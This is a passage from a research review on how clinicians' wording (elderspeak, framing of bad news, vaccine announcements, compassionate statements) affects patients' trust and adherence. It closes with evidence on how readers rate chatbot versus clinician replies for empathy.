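Shaw and Gordon group the features by what the speaker seems to want. Pet names, nursery words and praise express care, while directives, reflectives and tag questions exert control. "Stand up a minute, would you, sweetie?" does both, since the pet name makes an order sound like affection. Some features are unremarkable by themselves. "Sit down" is a normal thing to say to someone about to fall, and the plain version of the missed-dose message consists mostly of directives. A high count therefore doesn't prove the speaker was condescending, especially if most of it comes from short phrases and instructions.

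### Rejected care in a hospital

Shaw and colleagues recorded 88 care encounters, almost 11 hours, between 16 patients with dementia and 53 nursing staff. Staff used some form of elderspeak in 96.6% of the encounters. *Characteristics of elderspeak communication in hospital dementia care* (2022), which analyses the same recordings, reports that elderspeak made up 28.7% of what staff said to patients. Minimising words, childish terms and "we" for "you" were particularly common.

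During each encounter, a researcher in the room noted when the patient showed any of 13 kinds of resistance, from turning away to hitting. Patients resisted care in 43 of the 88 encounters (48.9%), most often by pulling away, crying or grabbing objects. Most of this resistance was fairly mild, and the average severity score in those 43 encounters was 5.9 on a scale that runs to 156. Two assistants coded the speech from the recordings without knowing which patients had resisted, so their expectations about resistance can't have influenced the count of elderspeak.

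The researchers then fitted a two-part model to estimate whether a patient would reject care and, if so, how severely. After adjustment for pain and sex, a 10% decrease in elderspeak was associated with 77% lower odds of rejection (odds ratio 0.23, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.68). When patients did reject care, the same decrease was associated with 16% lower severity, after adjustment for pain and delirium.

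An odds ratio of 0.23 corresponds to a drop from the observed rate of 48.9% to about 18%, with an interval of 3% to 39%. The 10% decrease in elderspeak appears to mean ten percentage points of the recorded time. Elderspeak filled only 11.7% of that time on average, and the rest was silence, neutral speech and other people talking. If that reading is right, the comparison is between an average encounter and one with hardly any elderspeak.

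Pain mattered about as much as elderspeak. Each one-point drop on a ten-point pain scale was associated with 73% lower odds of rejection, and when patients were in severe pain, the amount of elderspeak made much less difference. But the pain scale covers sounds, facial expression and body language, so a patient who cries and pulls away can score on both pain and rejection. The same researcher scored both, which makes them harder to separate.

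The features may not all be equally important. *Attention to Elderspeak* (Nagamine, 2026) reports that validation work on the Iowa scheme linked eight of the 11 features to more rejection of care.

### Whether elderspeak causes the resistance

The hospital study can't show whether elderspeak or rejection came first, because the model compares whole encounters. If a patient is already pulling away, a nurse may say "nearly done, sweetheart" to calm them down. The recording would then contain both elderspeak and rejection even if the words had no effect.

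A third factor could produce both the elderspeak and the resistance. In the same recordings, staff used more elderspeak with patients who had delirium, and more with each extra day in hospital. Patients with delirium also resisted more severely. The researchers adjusted for delirium in the severity model, but with only 16 patients, they could not adjust for everything that makes one patient harder to care for than another. They also recruited only patients who had already rejected care during their stay. The 48.9% rate is therefore too high for hospital patients with dementia in general, and the link with elderspeak might be weaker in patients who rarely resist.

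Recordings that preserve the order of events provide a better test. *Elderspeak Communication* (Williams, Herman and Gajewski, 2009) examined what nursing-home residents with dementia did after each kind of staff communication. The probability of resistance was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal adult talk. HealthDay, which covered the study when Williams presented it at a conference, reported that the 20 residents were filmed during tasks such as bathing and dressing, and that the probability after silence was 0.36. Since resistance was less likely after normal talk than after silence, part of the gap between elderspeak and normal talk may reflect a benefit of being spoken to like an adult.

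Williams and colleagues also found that staff were less likely to use elderspeak while a resident was resisting than while the resident was calm or cooperative. This is strong evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that staff use elderspeak because a resident is already resisting.

Staff may use elderspeak just before they do something unpleasant, and patients may be resisting the unpleasant thing rather than the elderspeak. Bridgstock, Pilnick and colleagues (2024), in *‘Alright my lovely’*, describe terms of endearment in British hospital wards as a way of softening what staff say or do. If so, staff will use them most when patients have most reason to object. In one exchange from a British ward, a caregiver says "Come on, lovely?" and "Just relax", the patient swears and complains of being hurt, and the caregiver answers "We're nearly finished now." The elderspeak comes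 before the outburst, but the pain is a more obvious reason for it.

Only an experiment can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the task, and Williams later led one in nursing homes. *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017) randomised 13 homes to a staff course called Changing Talk (CHAT) or a control group. The course teaches staff to recognise elderspeak and replace it, for example by saying "you" instead of "we" and explaining the task in a normal voice. The researchers filmed 29 staff with 27 residents before the course, after it or both, and again three months later.

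After the course, elderspeak fell by 13.6 percentage points from 34.6% of staff communication, and resistance fell by 15.3 points from 35.7%. Most of both improvements remained at three months. Although the two falls were similar in size, in the statistical model the drop in elderspeak accounts for only about a third of the fall in resistance. The course reduced elderspeak by an estimated 12.2 points, and each point of that drop was associated with 0.43 points less resistance, or about 5 points in total.

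Much of the rest could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Mealtime Interactions between Nursing Home Staff and Residents with Dementia* (Liu, Jao and colleagues, 2023), which reused the trial's videos, reports that residents could join only if staff had said they resisted care. People selected at a bad time tend to improve even without help. In the model, the residents who resisted most at the start improved most, which fits this explanation.

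Randomisation also supports only the claim that the course reduced elderspeak. The claim that less elderspeak led to less resistance rests on a correlation between the two changes, and staff who changed their speech most may also have become more patient or explained more. Shaw and Gordon mention a follow-up in which nursing homes that took the course reduced their use of antipsychotic drugs compared with the state as a whole, which is encouraging but has the same weakness. Research in hospitals is at an earlier stage. In *Adapting Education on Elderspeak Communication for Formal Caregivers in the Hospital Setting*, Shaw and Buchheit (2024) adapted the course after a pilot in which nearly all the participants skipped some of the activities.

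The sequence of events and the trial together make it likely that elderspeak provokes some resistance in people with dementia. The size of the effect is uncertain but probably well below what the hospital odds ratio suggests. None of these studies measured whether patients without dementia take their tablets or follow advice at home.

### How older adults judge elderspeak

Patients with advanced dementia often can't say what they think of the way staff talk to them, so researchers have asked other older people. In *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023) played 41 clips of hospital staff caring for patients with dementia to 31 listeners with an average age of 74.5. The listeners rated each clip from 1 to 5 for how patronising and how respectful it sounded. Some clips were neutral, some contained a single feature of elderspeak,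 and some combined a feature with an exaggerated voice.

Neutral clips averaged 1.7 for patronising and 4.0 for respectful. Averages for the 11 features ranged from 2.1 to 2.9 for patronising and from 2.8 to 3.8 for respectful. Ten of the features scored significantly worse than neutral speech on both scales. The differences are consistent but not large, as even the feature rated most patronising averaged near the middle of that scale.

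The exception was exaggerated praise, which sounded patronising only when the voice was exaggerated too. An exaggerated voice also made laughter more patronising and pet names less respectful. But it made short phrases more respectful and less patronising, possibly because "Sit down" sounds like an order in a flat voice and a lilting voice softens it.

The German patients in the study by Friedland and colleagues reacted much more strongly to elderspeak. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with "I feel treated disrespectfully" was 1.16 for the neutral video and 3.96 for the elderspeak video. Asked how they would feel as the patient, 34 of the 45 gave answers about being treated like a child or put down. One recalled a nurse calling them "my princess" the week before.

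Differences in study design may explain why the German patients were so much harsher than the American listeners. The German video combined pet names, informal address, "we" and a loud, slow voice, while most of the American clips isolated one feature or paired it with the voice. The German patients also imagined themselves in the scene and saw both versions one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. The American clips are closer to ordinary care because they come from real encounters, while the German videos better represent a nurse who uses elderspeak heavily.

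A minority of older people like elderspeak, and people who like being looked after tend to mind it less. Only one of the German patients preferred it, but that patient's reason was trust in the nurse. Four others had no preference, and one of them said that what counts is the help and the success of the treatment. Shaw and Gordon found similar variation in earlier studies. Patients in a rehabilitation hospital rated exaggerated intonation more positively than normal speech, and residents of nursing homes in New Zealand felt that elderspeak helped them form relationships with staff.

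These opinions and the recordings of resistance come from different groups. Friedland and colleagues excluded anyone with dementia, and the American listeners were judging speech to someone else. Patients with dementia might find the same words more comforting than the listeners did, or more threatening if they don't understand what is about to happen to them.

### Simplification and comprehension

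The main defence of elderspeak is that it helps older people understand. In *The two faces of elderspeak* (2026), the neuroscientist Adolfo García argues against rejecting it altogether, because some of its components are useful. He cites experiments in which older people followed directions better when sentences were simpler, or when speakers repeated and expanded on what they had said.

In the experiments that he and Shaw and Gordon rely on most, older adults were asked to follow a route on a map. In the first, the researchers simplified the sentences, added repetition and checks that the listener had understood, or did both. Each change improved performance, but combining them didn't improve it further. In the second, they compared simpler sentences with an exaggerated voice, which had a high pitch, long vowels and pauses before key directions. Only the simpler sentences helped, and their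 benefit disappeared when speakers also used the exaggerated voice.

In another experiment, older adults followed instructions to arrange blocks into a pattern. Those who heard the instructions in a high, loud and slow voice did worse than the others, and only their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose afterwards. But ordinary emphasis on important words helped older listeners remember more of a text in two other studies.

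Shaw and Gordon conclude that simplification should not count as elderspeak. They define elderspeak by its childish words and exaggerated voice, and treat simpler grammar, repetition and checking as normal adjustments between adults. This answers most of García's objection, because most of what he wants to keep falls outside their definition. It also changes how to interpret the Iowa scheme, which still counts short words and phrases as elderspeak. Shortening sentences without simplifying their structure had little or no effect on comprehension, so the shortness of "Sit back. Sit down." does little to make it easier to understand.

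García adds that speech becomes patronising through combinations of features. A simple sentence sounds helpful in a normal voice but implies that the listener is incapable when spoken in a sing-song voice. The map experiments and the German videos fit this idea, but the American clips show that single features can sound patronising too. He also proposes a hypothesis for future trials, that directive and exaggerated speech may become necessary in advanced dementia to hold a patient's attention or prompt them to act. The nursing-home recordings are evidence against this, at least as a general rule, because resistance was more common after elderspeak than after normal talk.

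Asking patients how well they understood can give a misleading measure of this. In some of the map experiments, older adults reported more trouble understanding younger speakers, who simplified their speech, than older speakers, who did not. Yet they followed the younger speakers' directions better. A survey would have favoured the less helpful instructions. A test of whether a simplified message about tablets works should therefore ask patients what they would do with the next dose, separately from whether they liked the message.

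### Framing the same advice differently

Elderspeak is a way of addressing patients, but clinicians also choose how to present a recommendation, for instance as an opportunity, a warning or something already settled. Albury and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship Between Clinician Language and the Success of Behavioral Weight Loss Interventions*, studied recordings of British family doctors offering patients with obesity a free place on a weight-loss programme. Some doctors presented the offer as good news, emphasising the opportunity and its benefits. Others presented it as bad news, focusing on obesity as a problem, and others were neutral.

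Patients who heard the good-news version were more likely to attend the programme and lost more weight than patients who heard the neutral version. The bad-news version had no clear advantage over the neutral one. Like refill records, attendance and weight don't depend on what patients report. All the doctors offered the same kind of help, so the comparison is closer to one of wording alone.

But nobody assigned the doctors a framing at random. A doctor may sound enthusiastic because a patient has just said they want to lose weight, and give warnings when a patient looks reluctant. The more motivated patients would then have attended and lost weight anyway. Doctors who present the programme as good news may also explain it better. The framings differed in content as well, since a doctor who describes benefits gives reasons to attend that a neutral doctor leaves out.

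For *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits* (2013), Opel and colleagues filmed American clinicians discussing childhood vaccines with parents. Some clinicians assumed the parents would vaccinate ("Well, we have to do some shots"), while others asked an open question ("What do you want to do about shots?"). Parents resisted more often after an open question. In a later analysis of vaccine visits, Opel and colleagues found that parents asked an open question were also less likely to accept all the vaccines by the end of the visit, but rated the visit more highly.

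Reactance theory predicts the opposite, that a command such as "have to" would increase resistance. The assumption may make vaccination sound like the normal thing to do, so parents don't notice a threat to their freedom. Reverse causation is again possible too. Clinicians may open with a question because they know a parent has doubts. Hesitant parents would then hear more questions and refuse more vaccines even if the wording had no effect.

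A similar assumption seems to help in dementia care. The NIHR, which funds health research in Britain, summarises findings that the wording "I am just going to…Is that alright?" increased agreement to requests among hospital patients with dementia. The wording implied that the task was about to happen. Shaw and colleagues gave an almost identical sentence, the one about borrowing a toe, as an example of minimising words. A phrase can therefore count as elderspeak and still make a patient more likely to agree, at least in some situations.

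A patient can agree without giving informed consent. "Is that alright?" offers a real choice only if the nurse stops when the patient says no. Shaw and Gordon similarly criticize tag questions for giving an illusion of choice. The same concern applies to an assistant that writes "I'll just book your vaccination for Tuesday, okay?" The message might raise uptake, but it relies on the patient not objecting, and it would work just as well for an appointment they don't need.

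### Features that survive in writing

Most features of elderspeak consist of words, so they can appear unchanged in a written message, such as a text about taking tablets. These include pet names, nursery words, "we" for "you", clipped phrases, directives, reflectives, minimising words, praise and tag questions. Laughter can be written only as "haha" or an emoji, which a reader can take as friendly or mocking. Exaggerated prosody and a nurse talking over a patient occur only in speech.

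Giving advice in text rather than speech should remove some of the harm. An exaggerated voice cancelled the benefit of simple sentences, and it was the only feature that all 45 German patients noticed; 91% noticed the pet names and 56% noticed the "we". Written praise may also be safer than spoken praise, since older listeners found praise patronising only in an exaggerated voice. A written command could be worse than a spoken one, because it lacks the intonation that made short phrases sound more respectful. An assistant that speaks aloud could bring back both the harm of an exaggerated voice and the softening effect of intonation.

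Patronising words can offend even without a patronising tone of voice. Many of the older studies in Shaw and Gordon's review used written scenes in which caregivers used pet names, "we" and phrases such as "now, now". Readers judged these caregivers to be less respectful, competent and trustworthy. Because the caregivers were fictional, it is unclear how closely the ratings match reactions to real speech. Younger adults generally found elderspeak more patronising than older adults did, so a panel of students would probably overstate how much an older patient minds being called "dear".

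Simpler vocabulary is harder to justify in writing than simpler sentences. García notes that healthy older people know more words than younger adults but process them more slowly, and suggests that slower speech may suit them better than easier words. Readers already control their own pace and can reread a sentence. An assistant writing to an older patient without dementia therefore has good reason to explain medical terms and simplify long sentences, but no reason to replace ordinary adult words with childish ones.

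## Randomised experiments on how clinicians word bad news and recommendations

The clinicians in the recordings chose their own words, often in response to the patient. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning the wording by chance, but varying what clinicians say in real consultations is difficult and can be unethical, as *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* explains. Many researchers therefore use video vignettes, short films in which actors perform a scripted consultation. They film the same scene more than once, changing only the lines they want to test, and ask viewers to imagine being the patient.

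### Bad news from an equally kind doctor

Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, tested whether patients think less of a doctor who brings bad news. They showed 100 patients with advanced cancer at one clinic in Houston two four-minute videos of a doctor talking to a woman with advanced cancer. She had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was a poor candidate for more. In one video, the doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatment options. In the other, he spoke vaguely about possible future treatments and said she might be able to have more if she became stronger. Both scripts contained five empathic statements, and the body language was the same. Two actors each performed both scripts, and each patient saw one script from each actor, in random order.

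Patients scored the doctor's compassion on a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). After the first video, the median score was 19 for the more optimistic doctor and 26 for the less optimistic one, a standardised mean difference of about 0.5. After seeing both videos, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one and 21 had no preference. Sixty-three patients rated the more optimistic doctor as trustworthy, while 39 rated the less optimistic one as trustworthy.

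Tanco and colleagues' experiment suggests that patients see a doctor as less compassionate for giving bad news, even when he gives it kindly. The less optimistic doctor was direct, but he expressed as much empathy as his colleague. The experiment didn't test bluntness, because no video showed a doctor giving the same news without the five empathic statements. The videos differed in medical content as well as mood, since one patient heard that treatment was over and the other heard that it might not be.

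The trust ratings are more worrying because patients trusted the optimistic doctor more for giving vaguer information to a woman who was unlikely to have more treatment. They also rated him as more able (73 patients, compared with 50), so their trust in both his competence and his intentions was the opposite of calibrated.

The scores also depended heavily on the order of the videos. Whichever doctor came second had a median score of 14, compared with 23 for the first. This difference is slightly larger than the one between the two messages over both viewings (15 and 23). Tanco and colleagues could separate the two effects because they had randomised the order, but the result shows that something other than the wording can easily change a compassion score.

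Studies of real consultations suggest that honesty does less damage over time. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies and found that telling patients their prognosis was either unrelated to the patient-doctor relationship or associated with a better one. In one study of 265 patients, researchers recorded visits and noted whether the oncologist discussed prognosis. Discussing it made no detectable difference to how patients saw the relationship in the following week and was associated with a stronger bond after three months. In a separate study of 590 patients, those who had heard an estimate of their life expectancy had a more accurate idea of it and were no sadder or more anxious than the rest.

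These studies are observational, and oncologists may be more willing to discuss death with patients they already get on with. Still, a rating taken minutes after bad news may mostly measure the patient's shock. The same applies to ratings from an assistant that asks "Was this helpful?" straight after an unwelcome test result.

### A few compassionate sentences

Other experiments add kindness without changing the news. The best known is *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?* (Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues, 1999), which randomised 123 breast cancer survivors and 87 women without cancer to watch one of two videos of an oncologist describing treatment options. The longer video added two segments in which the oncologist acknowledged the patient's worries, treated her feelings as understandable and offered support.

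Women who saw the longer video rated the oncologist as warmer and more caring, and were less anxious afterwards. They also thought the oncologist was more interested in what was best for the patient, which is close to trust in intentions. But the extra segments didn't affect which treatment the women chose, and both groups remembered fairly little of the information. *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression* (Kühne, Fauth and colleagues, 2021) later reported that women who saw the compassionate version recalled slightly less of the information accurately.

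Kühne and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with 136 German patients, 65 with a history of cancer and 71 with a history of depression or another mental illness. Each watched a clinician give a diagnosis of lymphoma or depression, either empathically or unempathically. On a scale from 1 to 4, trust averaged 2.85 after the empathic version and still averaged 2.58 after the unempathic one, an SMD of about 0.4. The unempathic version is closer to bluntness than anything in the Houston videos, because the clinician gave the same diagnosis in both versions but reacted differently to the patient.

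Meijers, Stouthard and colleagues (2022), in *Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects*, tested reassurance using videos of a conversation about chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer. The 160 viewers were women with cancer, survivors and healthy women. In half the videos, the oncologist added three short promises of support, such as "We will take good care of you, the best possible care." The promises raised viewers' trust, satisfaction and confidence that they could handle the future, and led them to expect less intense side effects. They had no detectable effect on anxiety, the main outcome, which Fogarty and colleagues had managed to reduce.

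Compassionate wording raises trust more consistently than it reduces anxiety, and it has not been clearly shown to improve recall. In an Italian experiment that van der Velden and colleagues include, 60 healthy women watched a bad-news consultation with or without reassuring comments. Those who heard the comments found the doctor more supportive but remembered no more of what the doctor said.

The reassurance in the Dutch videos also involved more than tone. One of the three promises was that the patient could ring the team at any hour. A patient might reasonably trust a clinic more for offering a night-time phone line, whoever mentions it and however they sound. If an assistant made the same promise for a clinic with no such line, the false reassurance could be dangerous, because a patient with a fever at midnight might rely on it.

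In *Preconsultation compassion video to reduce anxiety among patients*, Winn, Grana and colleagues (2024) tested the idea outside the laboratory by emailing a video to 2,043 people who had just booked a first appointment at an American cancer centre. Half received a 76-second introduction by the centre's medical director, and half received the same introduction with five compassionate statements added, based partly on the 1999 script. On arrival, 362 patients completed an anxiety questionnaire, and the median score was 7 out of 21 in both groups. Attendance was also similar, as 19% of patients sent the compassionate video cancelled or missed the appointment, compared with 18% of the others.

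Only a quarter of the patients said they had watched their video, and the typical patient had received it nine days before the appointment. Both facts could help explain why the video failed, but it didn't work any better among those who had watched it. These viewers gave the medical director a median compassion score of 20 out of 20 in both groups, so the extra statements could not have improved the typical rating. With about 45 viewers in each group, Winn and colleagues could have missed a small effect on anxiety. Still, when an introduction already seems kind, patients may not notice additional kindness.

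A separate survey suggests that patients may notice other things more. For *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, researchers asked 1,025 emergency patients which of 27 behaviours their physician had shown. Careful listening was most strongly associated with patients feeling that their physician was compassionate. This is only a correlation between two sets of answers from the same patients, but it is consistent with the results of the emailed videos, since the speaker in them couldn't listen to patients.

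### Announcing a vaccine or discussing it

The video experiments didn't test whether patients follow advice, because the viewers had no advice to follow. *Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2017) measured what families did. HPV is a virus that can cause cancer, and American guidelines recommend vaccinating all children against it at 11 or 12. The researchers assigned 30 clinics in North Carolina to one of three groups. In the first, a physician spent an hour training staff to announce the vaccine with a brief statement that assumed the parent was ready. In the second, the training taught staff to open a conversation about it. The third group had no training.

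The state's vaccination register covered 17,173 children aged 11 or 12. After six months, HPV vaccination had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained ones (95% interval 1.1 to 9.7), or about one extra child starting the vaccine for every 19. The conversation clinics did no better than the untrained clinics.

This result agrees with the recorded vaccine visits, and because the trial randomised which style each clinic learned, reverse causation can't explain the whole pattern. However, the trial tested training, which could change more than the clinicians' words.

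Malo, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training*, surveyed 83 clinicians in the trained clinics. The survey's example of an announcement was telling the parent that the child is due for three vaccines and then saying, "We'll give those at the end of the visit." Its example of a conversation was discussing the health benefits and asking, "What questions do you have?" A month after training, clinicians trained in announcements reported using them at 4.0 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), while those trained in conversations still reported using announcements at 3.3. The groups' wording therefore differed only modestly, and a larger difference in wording might have produced a larger difference in vaccination.

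The two courses were identical apart from the opening line. Both groups learned to draw out a parent's main concern, acknowledge it without judgement, state their own commitment to the vaccine and explain the science. So the successful approach was a direct opening followed by a considerate answer to any objection. Shah (2021) notes that few studies have examined what clinicians should say after the announcement, when a hesitant parent is most likely to need tact.

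Part of the benefit may have come from clinicians raising the vaccine more often. Those trained in announcements were more likely to say that their method was easy and saved time, which could lead a busy doctor to mention the vaccine to more families. Vaccination would then rise even if no parent found the wording more persuasive. An assistant wouldn't gain from this part of the effect, because it doesn't get tired or run late and can raise a subject with every patient whichever wording it uses.

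The size of the effect is also open to doubt. The researchers assigned 150 eligible clinics to groups before recruiting ten for each. If clinics knew which training was on offer, those that already favoured a direct style might have been more willing to accept training in announcements. The comparisons with untrained clinics also don't prove that announcements work better than conversations, because conversation training could have some positive effect. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because of the risk of bias and the imprecise estimate.

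Later trials are encouraging but tested wording less directly. In a trial with 267 clinics, *Coaching and Communication Training for HPV Vaccination* (Gilkey, Grabert and Heisler-MacKinnon, 2022) found that combining coaching with communication training increased the number of children who started the vaccine. *The potential population-based impact of an HPV vaccination intervention in Colorado* describes an earlier trial with 16 practices, in which a programme that included communication training raised the share of children starting the vaccine by 9.5 percentage points. But those practices also received fact sheets, a website for parents, pictures of the diseases and a decision aid, any of which could have changed parents' minds.

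### Commands and reactance

The success of announcements again seems to contradict reactance theory, which psychologists usually test with written messages. One group reads health advice full of commands such as "you must", and another reads the same advice phrased as suggestions, sometimes with a reminder that the choice is theirs. The first group tends to be angrier and to think of more objections. But these experiments typically measure only attitudes and intentions, within minutes of reading, so they provide stronger evidence that commands irritate people than that irritated people refuse treatment.

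The difference between an announcement and a command may reconcile the two sets of results. "Your child is due for three vaccines" is a statement about the child, with no "must" and no blame, so a parent can object without disobeying anyone. "You must vaccinate your child" makes the same recommendation a dispute over who decides. If this is right, patients tolerate directness about the facts and the recommendation much better than directness about their duty to comply.

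The average result could also hide a backlash among a few parents. Neither kind of training affected vaccination among the 37,796 patients aged 13 to 17. Many parents of unvaccinated teenagers have already turned the vaccine down or put it off, so announcements may work mainly on people with no firm objection. Parents with negative attitudes to vaccines are the most likely to hear an announcement as pressure, but Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* that no earlier experiment had tested clinicians' communication strategies on them.

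Another gap is how parents and adolescents feel about announcements. Weiss reports in *HPV vaccination* that Brewer and colleagues themselves called for research on this. If parents prefer open questions, as those in the recorded visits did, a clinic that chose its wording by satisfaction scores might well choose the less effective wording.

### First names, humour and casual speech

There is much less experimental evidence on informality. None of the experiments above varied whether the clinician used a first name, made a joke or spoke casually, and the other evidence is mostly about what clinicians do or what patients say they prefer. In an Italian survey, *Healthcare Professionals Describe Difficulties Encountered When Breaking Bad News to Oncology Patients*, 109 of 221 professionals said they often used the patient's first name when breaking bad news, 98 said they sometimes did, and 14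 said they never did. It did not measure how patients felt about this.

The German hospital patients' objections to informal address are a reason for caution, but the video they watched didn't test informal address separately from elderspeak. A clinic could run a simple, useful experiment by sending patients the same advice about tablets, addressed at random to "Mrs Keller" or "Anna", and using electronic monitors to compare how many tablets each group takes. Without trials like that, there is no good evidence that a clinician's informality improves or harms adherence. Humour is even harder to test, because a joke that suits one patient's diagnosis may be cruel for another's, and a single script can't represent jokes in general.

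### What viewers of a video can't tell us

Watching an actor deliver news is very different from hearing it about your own illness. Tanco and colleagues told their patients that the messages had nothing to do with their own disease, which was kind but removed their main reason to care about the messages. Someone who hears that their own treatment has failed might forget the doctor's manner, or might remember one cold sentence for years. The oncologist Teresa Gilewski asks in Bangor Daily News' *Doctors with bad news seen as less compassionate* (2015) whether patients would react differently in person, in a longer discussion or with a doctor they knew.

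The viewers are often not patients. For *Studying medical communication with video vignettes*, researchers recruited people aged 18 to 40 who had never had cancer, through university programmes in psychology and communication. Meijers and colleagues defend this practice by citing earlier experiments that found no difference between the responses of healthy women and those of patients. *All eyes on the patient* leaves open which group gives more realistic results. The Houston participants were patients, but they had heard bad news many times before, and people hearing it for the first time might react more strongly.

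In the German experiment, viewers of the empathic video felt more absorbed in it than viewers of the unempathic one, so some of the difference in trust might have come from how interesting the scene was. Viewers in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* couldn't pause or replay the videos, whereas a patient can reread an assistant's message or show it to a relative. Wording that makes little difference to what viewers remember could therefore still affect what a patient understands on a second reading.

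Some of these weaknesses matter less for an assistant than for a doctor. An assistant's message is also short and often one-way, and it may come from an assistant the patient has no history with. In those respects, a four-minute video is more like such a message than like a visit to a family doctor of 20 years. The large remaining difference is that the actors had faces and voices.

### Unwelcome advice from an assistant

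The table applies the experiments to four ways an assistant could tell a patient that one tablet hasn't controlled their blood pressure and that their doctor has prescribed a second. This assumes that patients respond to an assistant roughly as they do to a clinician.

| Wording | What the experiments predict |
|---|---|
| "Your blood pressure may still settle, and there is always more we can try." | High ratings for compassion and trust, although the patient has not learned that they need another tablet |
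| "You must start a second tablet." | Irritation and objections; the effect on taking the tablet is unknown |
| "What would you like to do about your blood pressure?" | Possibly a satisfied patient, but no clear gain in the number who start the tablet |
| "One tablet hasn't brought your blood pressure down enough, so your doctor has prescribed a second. That may be disappointing. If anything about it worries you, reply here and a pharmacist will ring you." | Lower ratings than the vague version, a little more trust than the same news without the acknowledgement, and perhaps more patients starting the tablet |

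The last version is the best supported, provided a pharmacist really will call. Its designers should expect it to score worse than the first in a satisfaction survey, but softening the news until the scores recovered would be a mistake. They have less reason to add more sympathy, since patients at the cancer centre didn't notice five extra sentences of it.

An announcement, which presumes the patient will agree, is appropriate only when the recommendation is as settled as the one for a routine vaccine. For choices on which sensible patients differ, such as between an operation and waiting, it would take the decision away from the patient, who has to live with the result.

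Even for a settled recommendation, the vaccine result may not carry over to tablets. When a parent goes along with an announcement, a nurse gives the injection before the family leaves, and the parent has nothing more to do. A patient who goes along with a message about a second tablet still has to collect it and take it every day, long after the message and without a clinician present.

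## How people rate chatbot replies, with and without knowing the source

Most studies of medical chatbots have measured perceived empathy rather than whether patients trust or follow the advice. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader judges a message to be, whatever its author felt. Researchers take a patient's written question, collect one answer from a clinician and one from a chatbot, hide the source and ask readers how empathic each answer is.

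### Blinded comparisons

Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that physicians had already answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues) gives this as an odds ratio of about 9.8, but that is the ratio of the two percentages, and the odds ratio is about 17. Part of the gap may reflect effort, since the physicians were answering strangers for free and wrote 52 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote 211.

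Similar studies followed. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 by November 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the humans. The reviewers could pool results from 13 studies, all of which tested versions of ChatGPT. The pooled standardised mean difference was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference of that size, a reader comparing one random reply of each kind would find ChatGPT's more empathic about 73% of the time.

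Results varied widely between studies, from −0.99 to 2.08, and chance explains almost none of the variation (I² was 97%). The highest figure comes from a Singaporean study of replies to complaints, in which the humans were patient relations officers, not clinicians. The spread among the nine GPT-4 studies implies that another study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from no advantage to an SMD of about 2.1. Chatbots were therefore generally rated as more empathic, but the average of 0.87 is a poor guide to the difference in any particular clinic.

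Both studies that favoured the humans came from dermatology. In one, dermatologists' replies scored higher than ChatGPT's. In the other, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chats with either dermatologists or Med-PaLM 2, a model designed for medical questions and given no instructions to sound empathic. The dermatologists used more of these expressions overall, but the model used more expressions of compassion.

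Two studies are too few to show that skin disease is a special case, and the setting may matter more than the specialty. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. These human replies most resembled ordinary care, and the results were split. In the dermatology study of ChatGPT, the clinicians' replies were rated higher by 0.99. In the study of messages to internal medicine clinicians and their staff, GPT-4's replies were rated higher by 0.48.

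### Observers and one-question scales

The raters in all 15 studies were proxy raters, meaning they judged replies written for someone else. They included clinicians, medical students, lay people and patients with the same disease as the person asking. A proxy rater can admire a sympathetic opening that a patient worried about a lump would skip to find out whether it is dangerous.

The result can also depend on who rates the replies. In a study of questions about lupus, rheumatologists reading in Chinese found ChatGPT's answers significantly more empathic than their colleagues' answers, while patients reading in Chinese saw no clear difference. In English, patients found ChatGPT's answers much more empathic, while rheumatologists saw no advantage.

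The scales are a second weakness. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most often a single question. Raters in one study scored how "empathetic or friendly" the response was, and Ayers and colleagues asked about "empathy or bedside manner". A reader can find a message friendly without feeling that the writer has understood the problem, and a single question can't separate the two judgments.

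The exception had 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rate answers on the CARE scale, a validated ten-item questionnaire. They scored ChatGPT's answers 1.38 points higher than neurologists' on a scale from 10 to 50, an SMD of 0.15, which is the smallest advantage among the pooled studies that favoured ChatGPT. The questionnaire may not be the reason, since the study also used the older GPT-3.5 and covered only four common questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the large effects found with one-question scales would hold for fuller measures of empathy.

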